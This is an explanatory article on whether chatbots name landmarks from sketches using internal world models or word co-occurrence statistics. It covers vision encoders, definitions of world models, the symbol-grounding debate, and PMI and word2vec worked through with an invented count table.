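# How a Chatbot Names a Famous Landmark from a Sketch: World Model or Word Statistics

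## What happens when a chatbot names a landmark from a sketch

A chatbot is a program that replies to typed messages in ordinary language, and most current ones also accept pictures. Many can name a famous building from a very poor drawing of it. For example, a user might draw four splayed legs, an arch between them and a lattice that tapers to a point, ask "What is this?" and get the reply "the Eiffel Tower". The drawing has no colour, no scale and no sign of Paris. It would fit Tokyo Tower and Blackpool Tower, two later lattice towers with a similar outline, nearly as well.

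People explain how a chatbot names a landmark from a sketch in two ways. One explanation is that the system has an internal model of the world, which includes the landmark's shape, location and relations to other things, and that it matches the sketch to this information. The other is that so much has been written about famous landmarks, much of it in English, that the system can pick out the name from a few cues without anything like a map. Which explanation fits depends partly on which parts of the system identify the landmark, so we first describe how the system works.

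### From tokens to a name

A chatbot runs on a language model, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. These pieces, called tokens, are usually words or parts of words, and each model has a fixed list of them. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), by Google DeepMind's Gemma Team, gives the list's size as 262,000 entries for Gemma 4, a family of models that anyone can download and inspect. Each entry has its own vector, a list of numbers. In Gemma 4 12B, which has 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), a vector contains 3,840 numbers and passes through a stack of 48 layers, as Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) note in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*.

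Each layer updates the vector at every position. An operation called attention mixes in information from earlier positions, and a small network then transforms the result. The numbers a layer computes for a token are the token's activations at that layer. "Tower" enters the first layer with the same vector in "the Paris tower" and "the Blackpool tower", but a few layers later its activations can differ, because attention has mixed in information from the word before it.

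After the last layer, the model turns the activation at the final position into one score for every entry in the vocabulary, a step that *From Semantic to Token Communication* (2026) sets out in its summary of how these models work. A standard formula converts the scores $s$ into probabilities:

$$p(w \mid \text{context}) = \frac{e^{s_w}}{\sum_{v} e^{s_v}}$$

The software picks a token $w$ according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the whole calculation again, so "The Eiffel Tower" comes out one token at a time.

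Training uses the same calculation. Developers run the network over an enormous body of text and, at each position, compare its probabilities with the token that came next. The penalty is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave that token, and an automatic procedure adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. The procedure contains no rule about towers, distances or shapes. Any information a text-trained network holds about the Eiffel Tower is there because it made some text easier to predict. Everyone in the dispute accepts this, but they disagree about what kind of internal structure such training produces.

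Further training, partly on example conversations, makes the predictor answer questions. Many current models, including Gemma 4, can also write out a reasoning trace before they answer. If the trace begins "four legs, an arch, iron lattice", the model has put the drawing into words and can then work from them.

### How a drawing gets in

A drawing contains no tokens, so a chatbot usually relies on a vision encoder, a separate network that turns an image into vectors. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes patch-based encoders, which cut the image into small squares, compute a vector for each, and use attention to share information among the vectors until each reflects both its own square and the picture around it.

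Under the resizing rule in Gemma 4's technical report, the larger models resize a square drawing to 768 pixels on a side when the limit is 280 image tokens. The software cuts the image into 2,304 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The 550-million-parameter encoder processes them and merges each three-by-three block of patches into one vector. The language model therefore receives the sketched tower as 256 vectors, many of which represent blank paper.

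Harwath and colleagues list CLIP among the common choices of encoder. CLIP's developers trained it on images paired with captions, adjusting it until each image's vector lay closer to the vector of its own caption than to those of other captions. An encoder trained this way has already processed pictures that people labelled "Eiffel Tower", so it has learned to link the tower's appearance with its name before a language model is involved.

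A connector then translates the encoder's vectors into the format of token vectors, and the software places them in line with the question, typically image first and text after, as in the layout that *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) gives. If $E$ is the encoder, $P$ the connector, $f$ the language model, $x$ the drawing and $q$ the question, the probability of an answer $a$ is

$$p(a \mid x, q) = f\big(a \mid [P(E(x));\ \mathrm{emb}(q)]\big)$$

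where $\mathrm{emb}(q)$ stands for the ordinary token vectors of the question and the square brackets mean "one after the other". The language model processes the image vectors exactly as if they were words.

The notation comes from *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026), which applies the design to GLM-5.2, a language model with 743 billion parameters and no vision of its own. The researchers joined it to the vision encoder from another model, Kimi K2.6, and trained only the connector between them, which has about 50 million parameters. The combined system scored 56.8% on MMMU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions with pictures, and 42.3% without the pictures.

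Lee and colleagues also asked whether the language model's layers assemble a concept from edges and textures or receive it more or less finished from the encoder. They concluded that the vision side delivers the concepts and the language model translates them into its own vocabulary. On an image of a dog on grass, the older method of reading activations, which compares each one directly with the output vocabulary, found "dog" only in the middle layers, which would suggest assembly. Lee and colleagues then used a method that estimates which word each activation pushes towards by the end of the network, and it found "dog" in the dog patches as early as layer 12 of 78. They also fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum that tests whether a property can be read from a set of vectors, to the connector's output. The probe separated object from background with a score of 0.96, where 1 is perfect and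 0.5 is guessing, and all 78 layers together added at most 0.03.

These results come from one encoder family and mostly from single training runs, and distinguishing a dog from a lawn is very different from distinguishing the Eiffel Tower from Tokyo Tower in a line drawing. Still, if the encoder handles landmarks as it handles dogs, it passes something close to "Eiffel Tower" to the language model, and the correct name is weak evidence about any map of the world inside that model.

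Some recent models drop the separate encoder. Gemma 4 12B feeds patches of 48 by 48 pixels into the language model after little more than a single multiplication, and the model's earlier layers seem to do the encoder's job instead. Harwath and colleagues gave the model 797 photographs, each with its own caption, with other photographs' captions and with no caption, and measured how much the accompanying text changed the vectors for the image. The text hardly changed them up to about layer 12, so those layers behave like an encoder working alone. *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) finds that the same model's output depends strongly on the activations at the image positions through layer 22. The first figure marks when text begins to affect the image vectors, and the second marks how long the model still draws on them. Both papers conclude that the earlier part of the network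 does an encoder's job.

### Three ways to deliver the sketch

A user can also present the same tower to a chatbot without uploading an image. They can type it as slashes, dashes and spaces arranged over twenty lines, or enter drawing code that lists strokes by their coordinates, such as a line from (20, 200) to (90, 10), another from (180, 200) to (110, 10), and an arc between the feet. They can also describe it in words, such as "a tall lattice tower on four splayed legs with an arch underneath".

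A chatbot can receive a sketch as an image, as characters or code, or as a verbal description, and each form tests quite different parts of the system. With an image, the vision encoder may do most of the matching. With characters or code, there is no encoder, and the language model gets a one-dimensional sequence of tokens. It has to work out that one slash sits above another from the number of characters between them. With a verbal description, a person has already interpreted the sketch, and the model only has to get from "lattice", "four legs" and "arch" to a name that often appears with those words. This is the easiest case for word statistics. They help much less with characters or coordinates, except that people also post finished character drawings of famous landmarks online with the name attached, and a model may have memorised one.

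A chatbot may also use tools. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) introduced two models, since retired from ChatGPT, that crop, zoom and rotate an uploaded picture while they reason. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new o3 and o4-mini models reason with images and tools* adds that such models decide when to search the web or run a program. A web search can supply the landmark's name, and a program can turn drawing code into a picture, so a chatbot given only code can work from an image instead. Anyone testing the model itself has to switch these tools off.

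Even people who use these systems daily disagree about how much help to allow in a test. On The Motte, a discussion forum, one participant in the *Culture War Roundup for the week of April 20, 2026* described testing ChatGPT on a small invented game that required keeping track of a changing position. ChatGPT made many errors until it began writing out the full position in text after each move. Other participants argued over whether giving a language model a notepad or a coding environment still tests the model itself. A test using the sketch clearly has to exclude search and image processing. Whether to allow a reasoning trace is harder to decide, since the model writes it unaided.

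Another easy control is to ask the question without the drawing. Lee and colleagues did this throughout, and on the art questions of one benchmark GLM-5.2 scored 63.3% without the pictures and 56.7% with them. Those percentages look like 19 and 17 right answers out of 30, a difference too small to show that pictures do harm, but the model could clearly answer most of the questions without them. A model asked to name "this famous landmark" without a drawing might well guess the Eiffel Tower.

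### The argument on The Motte

An undated thread on the same forum, *Is your "AI Assistant" smarter than an Orangutan?*, probably from mid-2025 judging by the models it mentions, contains an unusually clear statement of both explanations. The exchange starts with the question of how a language model correctly says that Mozart was not a fan of hip hop, when presumably nobody programmed that in. One commenter answers that it must have some kind of world model. That idea is older than these systems. According to Quanta Magazine, Kenneth Craik considered the power to model external events fundamental to both brains and calculating machines.

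He argues that a network learning to continue stories in which balls fall or characters travel between cities could in principle memorise every story, but that it is far more efficient to learn an implicit model of physics and geography. On this view, "pattern-matching" and "modelling the world" are compatible, because the patterns are in text about the world. He cites research that found language models develop structured internal representations of places and dates.

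A commenter who designs deep learning models for a living replies that "Mozart" and "hip hop" hardly ever occur together in a favourable sentence, which is enough to explain the answer. Another is unimpressed by the geography, writing that space and time are "perhaps the most obvious of clustering that you can possibly get". Books give the driving time from Los Angeles to San Francisco and mention that Los Angeles is in California, and he argues that one could approximate the map of the United States from enough remarks like these. People have drawn maps of the cities in the Book of Mormon from far sparser references.

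He then compares what the model learns to a net, in which places are nodes and the stated distances are strings that barely stretch. With enough strings, the net can lie flat in only one way, and the model learns that arrangement. If a new node is placed on the same surface with no string attached, the model can't infer anything about it, though someone with a real map could. The model can follow strings or stop partway along one, but it doesn't represent the surface itself.

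In the net analogy, if the strings fix the layout (apart from turning or flipping the whole net), they also fix the distance between every pair of nodes, including pairs that no text has ever compared. The economy argument is that storing the layout takes far fewer numbers than storing every distance. A thousand places have 499,500 distances between them, but 2,000 coordinates are enough to recover them all. This argument's weakness is that training only rewards predicting text that exists. That text repeats a few facts about famous places, and for those facts separate strings work just as well as a map.

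The analogy also tests the new node unfairly, because nobody can place a town they have been told nothing about. A fairer test would give a model the exact distances from an invented town to three known places that do not lie on one line, then ask how far the town is from somewhere else. On a flat surface, those three distances determine the town's location, so a model with usable coordinates can work out the answer, while a model with only strings can do no more than repeat the distances it was given.

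Neither commenter had run such a test. The sceptic pointed out that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, got lost in the simple two-dimensional world of Pokémon; his opponent blamed its poor vision. The sceptic admitted that technical failures are hard to tell apart from failures to generalise, and that his view of the overall evidence was an opinion. His narrower point, that a good grasp of well-known geography is poor evidence for a world model, is harder to dispute. It also applies to the sketch, because the Eiffel Tower must have about as many associations as any landmark.

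### Three questions in one

The question "Does it know what it's looking at?" combines three questions about the drawing, and a system could do well on one and badly on another.

One part of naming a landmark from a sketch is matching the strokes to a name. This can succeed without any other knowledge of the landmark, as when a child learns to say "Eiffel Tower" when shown a picture on a biscuit tin. Failures can also be informative, for instance if the chatbot still answers "the Eiffel Tower" when the drawing has features that only Tokyo Tower has.

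What the model has learned about the landmark, such as its city, height, material and builder, can be tested without a drawing. GLM-5.2 had already learned any facts it had about the tower before Lee and colleagues connected it to an encoder. The 50 million parameters they added let it take in pictures and left the language model's own parameters unchanged.

Another question is whether that knowledge is organised like the world. The model could state true facts about the tower without connecting them. If the facts are organised, the tower's position should fit with the positions of other landmarks, and the model should give correct distances or directions that no text has stated. The two sides on The Motte were arguing about this question, but a correct answer to the sketch bears most directly on whether the model can match a drawing to a landmark.

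## What counts as a world model

Researchers use "world model" for things as different as a map and a flight simulator. Some definitions concern what a system contains, and others concern what it can do. It is hard to test whether a chatbot's knowledge of the Eiffel Tower is organised like the world without first defining the term.

### From Craik's tide machine to a readable map

Most histories start with the Scottish psychologist Craik (1943), who in *The Nature of Explanation* defined a model as any physical or chemical system with a "similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates. A model doesn't have to look like its original. Craik's example was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys on levers that combines oscillations of different frequencies to reproduce the water level at a given place. He thought reasoning works the same way. A person translates an event into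 symbols, derives other symbols from them and translates the result back into an expectation about the world. This is how an engineer can judge whether a bridge will bear a train before anyone builds it. Craik suggested that brains carry a "small-scale model" of reality for trying out alternatives. He also expected every such model to break down somewhere, because it differs from the thing it imitates.

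Early AI programmers wrote such models by hand. Quanta Magazine gives the example of SHRDLU, a program from the late 1960s that could determine whether a pyramid can support a block because it contained a small model of a table top. Handmade models couldn't cope with more realistic settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them. Programmers know where a handmade model is because they wrote it, but nobody writes one into a language model, so researchers have to look for it. What they look for depends on how they define a world model.

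In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Melanie Mitchell (2025) describes world models as compressed, simulatable models of how parts of the world work, which capture causes and yield predictions. A long list of stored answers fails this strict definition because it isn't compressed, and a table of things that tend to occur together fails because it omits causes.

Mitchell also presents a scale from Jacob Andreas of MIT, who ranks models by the questions they help a user answer. The lowest level is a look-up table of fixed answers. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the Sun, and an orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, shows where the planets will be tomorrow. Only a simulator that includes gravity can show how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were 5% heavier. For the Eiffel Tower, the look-up table might contain "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris", while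 the map would place the tower among other landmarks. A model at the orrery's level could show where the tower's shadow falls at four in the afternoon, and a simulator could work out whether the tower would stand with one leg removed. Mitchell puts the geography that researchers find in word vectors at the level of a map. In early 2025, she knew of little evidence for detailed simulators inside language models.

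Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, also thinks of a world model as a simulator. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes his design for a system with a separate world-model module. The module estimates what the senses miss and predicts what will happen next, including the results of actions the system might take. More recently he called "world model" a buzzword and defined it as something that lets an AI system "predict the consequences of its own actions", according to ABC News' *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI* (2026). Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains systems by trial and error, use nearly the same definition, in which the model predicts the next state from the current state and an action.

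People who use the phrase this way often contrast world models with language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for example, describes the goal of language models as learning meaning from patterns in text, and the goal of world models as learning causal relations in order to simulate future states. In practice, a language model can also do the job of a world model, whatever its internal organisation. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes WebDreamer, a system that has a language model describe what each possible click on a web page would do before it chooses one.

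Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, mostly use a looser sense. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, don't require any simulation of actions. For them it is enough that the network represents the current state of the world in some nontrivial way. They split the network in two: $f_1$ turns the input into activations and $f_2$ turns the activations into an output. If $w$ is the state of the world and $\alpha(w)$ is the text people write about it, the activations contain a world model when there are two simple functions, $g$ and $\varphi_1$, such that

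$$g\big(f_1(\alpha(w))\big) = \varphi_1(w)$$

For landmarks, $\varphi_1$ could be looking up latitude and longitude in an atlas, and $g$ could be a linear probe. The equation holds when the atlas coordinates match those the probe computes from the network's activations as it processes people's writing. Real networks satisfy it only approximately. Both functions have to be simple, because a complicated enough $g$ could compute the coordinates itself, and the match would then reveal nothing about the network.

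This definition doesn't depend on performance. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a stored list of move sequences, and Li and colleagues see no use in saying it has a model of the game. They also point out that a network that reinforcement-learning researchers call a "world model" doesn't necessarily contain one under this definition. So two people can disagree about whether a chatbot has a world model while agreeing on everything it does.

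### Five conditions for the Eiffel Tower

Much of the disagreement is about how much to demand. One can turn the definitions into five conditions, roughly from the weakest to the strictest:

1. A simple function can read information about the tower, such as its latitude, from the model's activations.
2. The information is arranged as the world is, so that the tower's position fits the positions of other landmarks.
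3. The model uses this information when it answers.
4. The model can answer questions about the tower that no text has answered.
5. When one fact about the tower changes, the model changes the facts that depend on it and leaves the others alone.

The conditions aren't in strict logical order, since a model could meet the fourth but fail the first if its internal structure were too tangled for any simple probe to read.

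The first condition is easy to meet by accident. A linear probe on Gemma 4 12B has 3,840 adjustable weights, one for each number in an activation, so it can usually fit any latitudes, even random ones, for up to 3,840 landmarks. The information may also come straight from the input. Li and colleagues call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function can read it from the input, and "emergent" only if no equally simple function can read it from the output. They note that counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear picture of geography, so they want more work done before calling the map that Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark read from language models "learned".

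To test the second condition, researchers can fit the probe on some landmarks and try it on others. If a probe fitted without the Eiffel Tower still places it in northern France, the model stores the tower's position in the same format as the positions of the other landmarks. This is what Craik called a relation-structure and what Andreas calls a map. It is also roughly what the sceptic on The Motte denied when he compared the model's knowledge to a net of strings.

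A map can sit in the activations without affecting any answer, which is why the third condition requires an intervention. Li and colleagues illustrate it with a network that other researchers had trained to continue Amazon reviews, in which a single unit tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. When the researchers held the unit at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they held it at one, it wrote positive text. With the tower, one could shift the activations until the probe gives Blackpool's coordinates, then ask which sea is nearest and which currency visitors need. In the notation above, with $z$ for the activations, there has to be a function $\varphi_2$ such that

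$$h(f_2(z)) = \varphi_2(g(z))$$

where $h$ picks out one aspect of the output, such as the country it names. Li and colleagues don't expect coordinates or anything else so simple to determine a chatbot's whole output. They speculate that general-purpose systems have at most "local" world models, which work for some subjects and not for others. A good map of where landmarks are would then be little evidence that the model also represents their shapes.

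Testing the fourth condition requires questions whose answers follow from facts about the world but that nobody has written down. For example, a person at the top of Blackpool Tower who faces the Eiffel Tower has Tokyo Tower on their left. This follows from the three towers' positions, but probably no training text mentions it. Guessing gets half of such left-or-right questions right, so a test needs many of them. A model with a reasoning trace could also recite the three pairs of coordinates from memory and work out the directions in the trace. It would then answer a new question correctly without showing that its activations contain a map.

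The fifth condition is the closest to what Mitchell and LeCun ask for. If someone moved the Eiffel Tower to Blackpool, it would be in England, near the Irish Sea, and Paris would have lost a landmark, but the tower's height, material and builder would stay the same. A model that has merely stored "Eiffel Tower, Blackpool" as a new fact might still direct visitors to the Seine. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) repeats an assessment from earlier work that causal models for such what-if questions are "largely absent" from current agents, meaning language models that plan and act.

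### The argument from prediction

The usual argument for expecting a text predictor to meet the stricter conditions has three premises: text describes a structured world, the best prediction of text tracks that structure, and training finds the best prediction. If all three hold, a trained language model tracks the structure of the world.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, relies on the first premise when he calls text "a projection of the world", in a remark that Mitchell quotes. Henry Farrell doubts how far this goes. His *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* (2025) sets out the view, associated with the psychologist Alison Gopnik, that language models work on what people have written, not on the world they were writing about. What people write about the Eiffel Tower includes novels, advertisements, jokes and old mistakes, and a good predictor has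 to predict those too. *From task structures to world models* (Yildirim and Paul, 2023) likewise counts the world as only one of several things that shape text, along with the rules of a language and the tasks people use it for. This weakens the premise without refuting it. Text still carries a lot of information about where Paris is, and much less about a small town that few people have described.

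The second premise rests on the economy argument from The Motte, that a layout takes far fewer numbers to store than separate facts do. In Chris_Leong's forum thread *What evidence is there of LLM's containing world models?* (2023), the commenter jacob_cannell describes how a model could use such a layout to answer "What country is south of Chad?" It would start from Chad's coordinates, move south by about the size of Chad and name the country there. Yildirim and Paul similarly argue that a network has to compress its training text because it has too few parameters to memorise it.

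But they add that there are many ways to compress the same data, and call the step from compression to world models a leap of faith. A large collection of local rules of thumb also compresses text. One rule might raise the probability of "Eiffel" after "iron", "lattice" and "Paris", and another might link "Blackpool" with "Lancashire", with nothing to keep the rules consistent.

Yildirim and Paul's test of GPT-4, the 2023 model, suggests how such rules show up in a model's answers. They asked ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and GPT-4 correctly chose the ball on the box every time. When they replaced "ball" and "box" with "sphere" and "cube", it answered wrongly eight times out of ten. The physics is the same, so they suggest that the model may have been comparing how plausible the phrases sounded. Newer models may well pass this test, but the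 method is still good, and it would also work for replacing "the Eiffel Tower" with "the lattice tower on the Champ de Mars".

A made-up example shows how weakly training could favour a map. Suppose rules of thumb predict the right word as well as a map does on 999 out of 1,000 landmark questions in the training text. On the remaining question, the map raises the probability of the right word from 0.1 to 0.9. The training penalty $-\log p$ then falls by about 2.2 on that question, or 0.0022 per question on average. The map is still the better predictor, so the second premise still holds, but almost none of the training signal favours the map.

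That makes the third premise the weakest. Training ends when the developers decide to stop, so it finds a good predictor but perhaps not the best one. Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025), says that networks with many parameters can store huge collections of specific rules. She guesses that people form abstract models partly because their memory, speed and energy are limited. If she is right, training is less likely to produce an abstract model in a larger network, at least on familiar subjects.

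The commenter jacob_cannell thinks the size of the network is irrelevant. He judges a model by how well it predicts each new passage during training, before it has learned from that passage, and memorised passages don't help it predict new ones. This is a good reply to the claim that language models merely memorise. It is a weaker reply to the claim that they use rules of thumb, because a rule linking "lattice" and "Paris" to the Eiffel Tower also works on a new travel article. Another commenter, ChristianKl, replied that the economy argument is a reason to expect world models but doesn't prove that any particular model uses one to answer a given question.

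Quanta Magazine favors the rules-of-thumb explanation, partly because of experiments on networks that learned to play Othello or give directions in Manhattan. But both explanations can be true of the same network. Mitchell accepts that the Othello network holds a readable picture of the board and uses it to choose moves, and she also reports evidence that it computes this picture from many local rules. Li and colleagues think many networks may combine a world model with miscellaneous shortcuts. A network can therefore meet the first three conditions while relying on rules of thumb. The fourth and fifth are stronger evidence of a world model if the questions are far enough from anything in the training text, because separate rules should start to contradict one another there.

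### Whether "Eiffel Tower" refers to the Eiffel Tower

Even if a model met all five conditions, it would still be an open philosophical question whether its words refer to the tower or only mean something to the people who read them. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised this problem in 2020 with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, stranded on neighbouring islands, send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which, but has never seen the things they describe. It then cuts the cable and answers the messages itself.

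Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus would fail once a castaway asked something like how to build a coconut catapult. Their prediction is about behaviour, much like the fourth condition. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, drop this prediction because language models often answer such questions plausibly. In their version, the castaways may never notice the switch, yet the octopus's messages still seem to have no meaning apart from what the castaways read into them.

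Coelho Mollo and Millière connect this to an older puzzle from Stevan Harnad. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary can look up one string of symbols after another without ever connecting them to anything outside the dictionary. The vector grounding problem is the same puzzle for language models, which compute with vectors that seem to lead only to more vectors.

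"The Vector Grounding Problem" distinguishes five things that people mean by "grounding". A word can be connected to the thing itself, to sights and movements, to other words, to an understanding that two speakers share, or to facts in a database. The paper argues that only the connection to the thing itself, called referential grounding, solves the problem. By this standard, a vision encoder isn't enough. It links "Eiffel Tower" to pictures of the tower, but the vectors for the pictures need a connection to the world just as much as the vectors for the words.

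Relations between words aren't enough either, because many different networks of relations are internally consistent, and something has to determine which one is about our world. In the net analogy, likewise, the net alone doesn't distinguish Europe from its mirror image.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that language models can overcome this problem. On the theories they draw on, an internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and if the system came to use it for that purpose through learning or selection. The second condition allows a state to be wrong. Smoke carries information about fire, but it can't be wrong about fire because it has no such purpose. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that text carries information about the world through the people who wrote it, and that some language models, particularly those further trained on human feedback, have the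 kind of history the second condition requires. If so, a model could refer to the Eiffel Tower without having processed a picture of it.

Yildirim and Paul say language models have "instrumental knowledge", the ability to give relevant and mostly true answers across many tasks. They think the models may also have, to a limited degree, "worldly knowledge", which requires that the answers draw on a world model. By this distinction, a chatbot that correctly names a landmark from a sketch shows instrumental knowledge, but not necessarily worldly knowledge.

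Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don't know anything*, object that crediting language models with knowledge treats them as agents when they are models. They also reject what it implies about causal understanding. Kelvin's tide predictor illustrates the first objection. It has the same structure of relations as the tides, and people can learn about the tides from it, but nobody says it knows anything about the sea. Defenders could reply that a chatbot answers a far wider range of questions, though it isn't obvious that answering more questions means it knows anything.

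*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that meaning comes from the practice of giving and assessing reasons, and that an internal representation has significance only through the people who interpret it. No improvement in the model could change this position. A language model could therefore place the Eiffel Tower correctly among all the landmarks of Europe and work out what would follow from moving it, and philosophers could still dispute whether the model's words refer to the tower.

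## What word co-occurrence can and cannot recover

The simplest version of the word-statistics explanation uses only counts of which words appear near each other. These counts can pick out the Eiffel Tower from a short description, and they also contain a rough map of the United States. They fail on other questions, including some that people find very easy, and these failures make the explanation testable.

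### Counting the words around a name

To collect co-occurrence counts, a program moves a window of a few words along a body of text and records every pair of words that fall inside it. The idea behind this is the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. Raw counts make a poor measure of association, though, because common words appear near everything. In *Grounding the Ungrounded* (2014), Recchia and Louwerse give the example of "horse", which occurs near "the" more often than near "saddle". Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, corrects for this by comparing how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

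$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c) = \log \frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

Here $p(w,c)$ is the share of all recorded pairs that consist of $w$ and $c$, and $p(w)$ and $p(c)$ are the shares that contain each word. PMI is zero when the words occur together as often as they would by chance, positive when they occur together more often, and negative when they do so less often.

The table below uses invented counts for four landmarks and five words. Each cell gives the number of pairs, with the PMI (natural logarithm) in brackets.

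| | iron | lattice | Paris | red | bay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | 300 (0.41) | 60 (0.00) | 600 (0.57) | 30 (−1.90) | 10 (−3.00) | 1,000 |
| Tokyo Tower | 30 (−0.29) | 30 (0.92) | 40 (−0.53) | 90 (0.81) | 10 (−1.39) | 200 |
| Blackpool Tower | 40 (0.69) | 20 (1.20) | 25 (−0.31) | 10 (−0.69) | 5 (−1.39) | 100 |
| Golden Gate Bridge | 30 (−1.54) | 10 (−1.44) | 15 (−2.76) | 270 (0.66) | 375 (0.99) | 700 |
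| Total | 400 | 120 | 680 | 400 | 400 | 2,000 |

If words were paired at random, the Eiffel Tower and "iron" would be expected to form 1,000 × 400 / 2,000 = 200 pairs. The table has 300, or 1.5 times as many, so their PMI is the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41. "Lattice" has a PMI of zero with the Eiffel Tower, even though it appears near that name more often than near any other.

Suppose someone describes a "tapering iron lattice tower". "Tapering" and "tower" fit the three towers about equally well, so the choice between them depends on "iron" and "lattice". The PMI values for those two words add up to about 1.9 for Blackpool Tower, 0.6 for Tokyo Tower, 0.4 for the Eiffel Tower and −3.0 for the bridge, which makes Blackpool Tower the best match on association alone.

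This happens because PMI removes the effect of how often each name occurs. To find the most probable name, we have to put that effect back. If we treat each word in the description as separate evidence, we multiply a landmark's share of all pairs by each word's ratio of observed to chance pairs. For the Eiffel Tower, this gives 0.5 × 1.5 × 1.0 = 0.75. Blackpool Tower gets 0.05 × 2.0 × 3.33 = 0.33, Tokyo Tower gets 0.19, and the bridge gets 0.02. Scaled to add up to 100%, the probabilities are 58% for the Eiffel Tower, 26% for Blackpool Tower, 15% for Tokyo Tower and 1% for the bridge. The description fits the look-alikes at least as well as it fits the Eiffel Tower, but the Eiffel Tower is still the most probable name because people write about it so much more.

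Adding "red" to the description changes the answer from the Eiffel Tower, which falls to 15%, to Tokyo Tower, which rises to 57%. A chatbot that makes the same switch when a description gains the right detail has therefore done no more than this small table can do.

### From counts to static word vectors

Each row of PMI values is a list of five numbers, so it can serve as a vector for a landmark. The usual way to compare two such vectors, $u$ and $v$, is cosine similarity:

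$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In the invented table, the Eiffel Tower has a cosine of 0.73 with Blackpool Tower, 0.31 with Tokyo Tower and −0.48 with the Golden Gate Bridge. Two names can have a high cosine without ever sharing a sentence, by appearing near some of the same words.

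In *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), Levy and Goldberg used a vocabulary of 189,533 words from Wikipedia, which gives a table of about 36 billion cells. Many of those word pairs never occur together, so their PMI is the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity. A common fix is to replace every negative PMI with zero. Levy and Goldberg see some sense in this, because people easily think of "snow" with "Canada" but would struggle to name words that are unlikely to appear near "Canada".

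The program word2vec instead compresses the information into a few hundred numbers per word, called a static word vector. As *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (2024) explains, each word has only one vector, so "Eiffel" gets the same numbers in a sentence about Gustave Eiffel's bridges as in one about the tower.

In its most common form, word2vec learns to distinguish real pairs of neighbouring words from fake ones. For each real pair in the text, it makes $k$ fake pairs by combining the same word with randomly drawn neighbours. It gives the word a vector $\vec{w}$ and the neighbour a vector $\vec{c}$, and converts their dot product into a probability that the pair is real. Training adjusts both vectors to make these probabilities more accurate.

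It wasn't obvious what this procedure computes until Levy and Goldberg proved that, with long enough vectors, the best solution is

$$\vec{w} \cdot \vec{c} = \mathrm{PMI}(w,c) - \log k$$

Suppose the words $w$ and $c$ occur as a real pair $\#(w,c)$ times in a text with $N$ pairs. For each real pair, word2vec also generates $k$ fake ones, drawing common words more often, so $w$ and $c$ turn up as a fake pair about $k\,\#(w)\,\#(c)/N$ times. The best estimate of the odds that the pair is real is the first number divided by the second. Word2vec models these odds as $e^{\vec{w}\cdot\vec{c}}$, so taking logarithms gives $\vec{w}\cdot\vec{c} = \log\frac{\#(w,c)\,N}{\#(w)\,\#(c)} - \log k$.

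Vectors of a few hundred numbers can't match every cell of such a large table. Word2vec allows larger errors for rare pairs than for frequent ones, so Blackpool Tower's vector is probably less reliable than the Eiffel Tower's. According to *On the Dimensionality of Word Embedding* (2018), GloVe, the other widely used program, has a different training rule but compresses a table of logarithms of counts. Li and colleagues point out that GloVe's developers published simpler vectors, calculated directly from the counts, that come remarkably close to their final ones.

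### Maps from newspaper text

If nearby places appear in similar contexts, we should be able to recover a map from text that contains no coordinates. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, tried this with 50 large US cities and samples of three newspapers from the mid-1990s. They counted which words appeared in which paragraphs and compressed the counts to 300 numbers per word. This allows two cities to be similar even if no paragraph mentions both, which matters in a small sample. They then calculated the cosine for every pair of cities and used multidimensional scaling, which arranges points on a plane so that similar items lie close together.

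The correlation $r$ measures how well the map recovered from word co-occurrence matches the real one, where 1 means that the two coincide after shifting, turning and rescaling and 0 means that they are unrelated. It was 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*. Even the *Wall Street Journal* map accounts for only 28% of the variation in the cities' positions. Still, it is surprising that the method works at all, given how much else affects the counts. For example, the similarity between New York and New Orleans was 0.88, presumably because both names contain the word "new".

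News stories often begin with a city and its state, so shared state names might have produced the pattern. Louwerse and Zwaan checked this by counting how often two cities appeared within four or five words of each other in a collection of a trillion words. These counts gave an $r$ of 0.32, so the newspaper format isn't the whole explanation.

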